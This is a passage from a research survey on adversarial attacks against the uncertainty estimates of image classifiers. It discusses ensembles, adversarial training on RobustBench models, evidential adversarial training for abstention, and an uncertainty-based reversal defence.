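Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 pictures from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain pictures removed mainly the unfamiliar ones. When the attacker perturbed the unfamiliar pictures, the networks rejected familiar pictures first. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the stabilising attack succeeded completely against the ensemble and the networks with dropout added after training, while networks trained with dropout were somewhat more robust.

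The two studies disagree about ensembles, but they measured different things. Ledda and colleagues measured how far many small steps could lower the uncertainty. They found ensembles the least robust method, with a variance of about 10⁻⁶ at 8/255, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how badly a single step could disrupt the ranking of predictions, and found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient still. An ensemble with a tiny variance can still rank predictions correctly if the variance is smaller for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

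### Does adversarial training protect the estimates?

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, by the same group, argues on theoretical grounds that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates because it makes networks less confident.

Consider a two-class problem with so much data that only aleatoric uncertainty remains, and let z be the true probability of class A for some input. Ordinary training with cross-entropy has its optimum where the model's probability a equals z. In adversarial training, suppose the attacker can always shift the model's probability by β away from the correct label. The average loss becomes

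−z log(a − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − a − β),

which is lowest at a = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best probability falls from 0.9 to 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

After adversarial training, an overconfidence attack has to start from a higher entropy. An underconfidence attack is also harder, because the decision boundary, where the entropy peaks, is harder to reach. But the proof shows only that clean inputs have higher entropy, not that an attacker can move the entropy less. It also assumes the same β for every prediction.

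The paper tested this second point on 23 defended models from RobustBench, 15 trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using the benchmark's usual attack budgets. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, it measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that 150 steps of PGD could produce. The average gap on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model with a gap of 0.15 that the paper marks as unreliable because its gradients are misleading. On ImageNet, the average gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

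The average gap is loosely related to robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 71.1% robust accuracy, had an average gap of 0.37. A model with 52.5% had a gap of 0.34, and one with 63.9% had the largest gap, 0.92. The classifier tests included no undefended model for comparison. The paper compares a defended and an undefended network for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Their average gaps were 0.25 and 2.64, out of a possible 3.04, but the networks had different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

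Some attacks still do considerable harm. The paper used entropy to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones, then lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For five of six defended networks, the separation score fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, which also had the largest gap, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

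Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an adversarially trained network and concluded that such training gives no significant protection against their attack. The two results are compatible because a narrower range of entropy limits how extreme the estimates can become, but may still be wide enough to ruin the ranking. For example, if a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.5 and a wrong one has 0.6, an attacker who can move each by slightly more than 0.05 can reverse their order.

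All the RobustBench tests use entropy, so they don't show whether adversarial training would also protect the dropout variance that Tuna and colleagues use.

### Training for robust abstention

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared methods of adversarial training by how well the resulting networks abstain. Their main measure is the share of all pictures that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage. It depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. If a share e of the predictions is wrong, even a perfect ranking leaves an average of e²/2, because the classifier must accept errors once coverage exceeds 1 − e. Subtracting this minimum gives a rough measure of the ranking alone. These are results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with basic data augmentation:

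| Training method | Robust accuracy | Accepted errors, average | Minimum at that accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.70% | 0.62 |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82% | 11.08% | 1.74 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.60% | 1.67 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.38% | 10.70% | 9.95% | 0.75 |

TRADES is more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, yet it accepts more errors on average. IKL-AT, a more recent method that limits how far an attack can change a network's outputs, has the same problem. It has the highest accuracy in the table, but its ranking is nearly as poor as that of TRADES.

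Evidential adversarial training is the method that Sournac and colleagues propose. The network outputs an amount of evidence e(c) ≥ 0 for each class, and its probabilities are

p(c) = (e(c) + 1)/S, with S = Σ (e(c) + 1).

The classifier computes evidence e(c) for each class c and gives that class a probability of (e(c) + 1)/S, where S is the sum of e(c) + 1 over all classes. Evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes gives S = 12 and probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Evidence of 89, 19 and 9 gives the same probabilities with more support, since S = 120. Training rewards evidence for the correct class on clean images and penalises any change that an attack causes in the logarithms of e(c) + 1, which covers changes to both the probabilities and S. The classifier uses the entropy of the probabilities to decide when to abstain, so S doesn't directly affect which predictions it accepts.

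The new method ranks predictions much better than TRADES or IKL-AT, and about as well as standard adversarial training, as measured by the excess in the last column. Its advantage over standard adversarial training in this comparison therefore comes from higher accuracy. It averaged 71.84% accuracy and 6.52% accepted errors across clean and attacked pictures and four kinds of augmentation, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for the best earlier method.

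During training, Sournac and colleagues' method perturbs pictures to change the evidence as much as possible. When they replaced this objective with plain cross-entropy, accepted errors fell from 6.67% to 6.38%, while accuracy fell only from 71.51% to 71.26%. Attacking the loss alone, with no added signal, thus produced training pictures that were at least as good for abstention.

AutoAttack and PGD, the attacks used for evaluation, try to change the predicted class and ignore the acceptance rule. An attacker who also tried to satisfy that rule might get more errors accepted. *Bayesian selective scan for robust long-horizon action recognition via reliability-aware discretization* (2026), which builds uncertainty into a model that recognises actions in video, acknowledges the same limitation. Its tests use FGSM and PGD, and its gains might shrink if an attacker targeted the part of the model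 that estimates uncertainty.

### Lowering uncertainty to undo an attack

A defender can also try to repair a suspicious picture instead of rejecting it. In *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna and colleagues propose a reversal method that uses uncertainty to return an adversarial picture to its original class. They report a success rate of about 95% in the worst case, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

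The method relies on the fact that lowering the uncertainty moves a picture back across the decision boundary if the picture hasn't yet passed the peak of uncertainty. The same effect can make the paper's BIM-B attack undo its own success.

Tuna and colleagues designed the reversal for attacks such as DeepFool, which leave pictures close to the boundary. DeepFool doesn't account for any later repair, so a high success rate against it applies to attackers who don't know about the defence. An attacker who did know would count an attack as successful only if the prediction was still wrong after the reversal. They would therefore have a reason to use more of the budget and go past the peak, as BIM appears to do on MNIST at ε = 0.30, although it doesn't try to lower the uncertainty.

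How well reversal protects against an informed attacker depends on how much larger the perturbation must be to get past the peak. If the usual budget already allows a perturbation that large, the defence may stop only attackers who try to keep their changes as small as possible.
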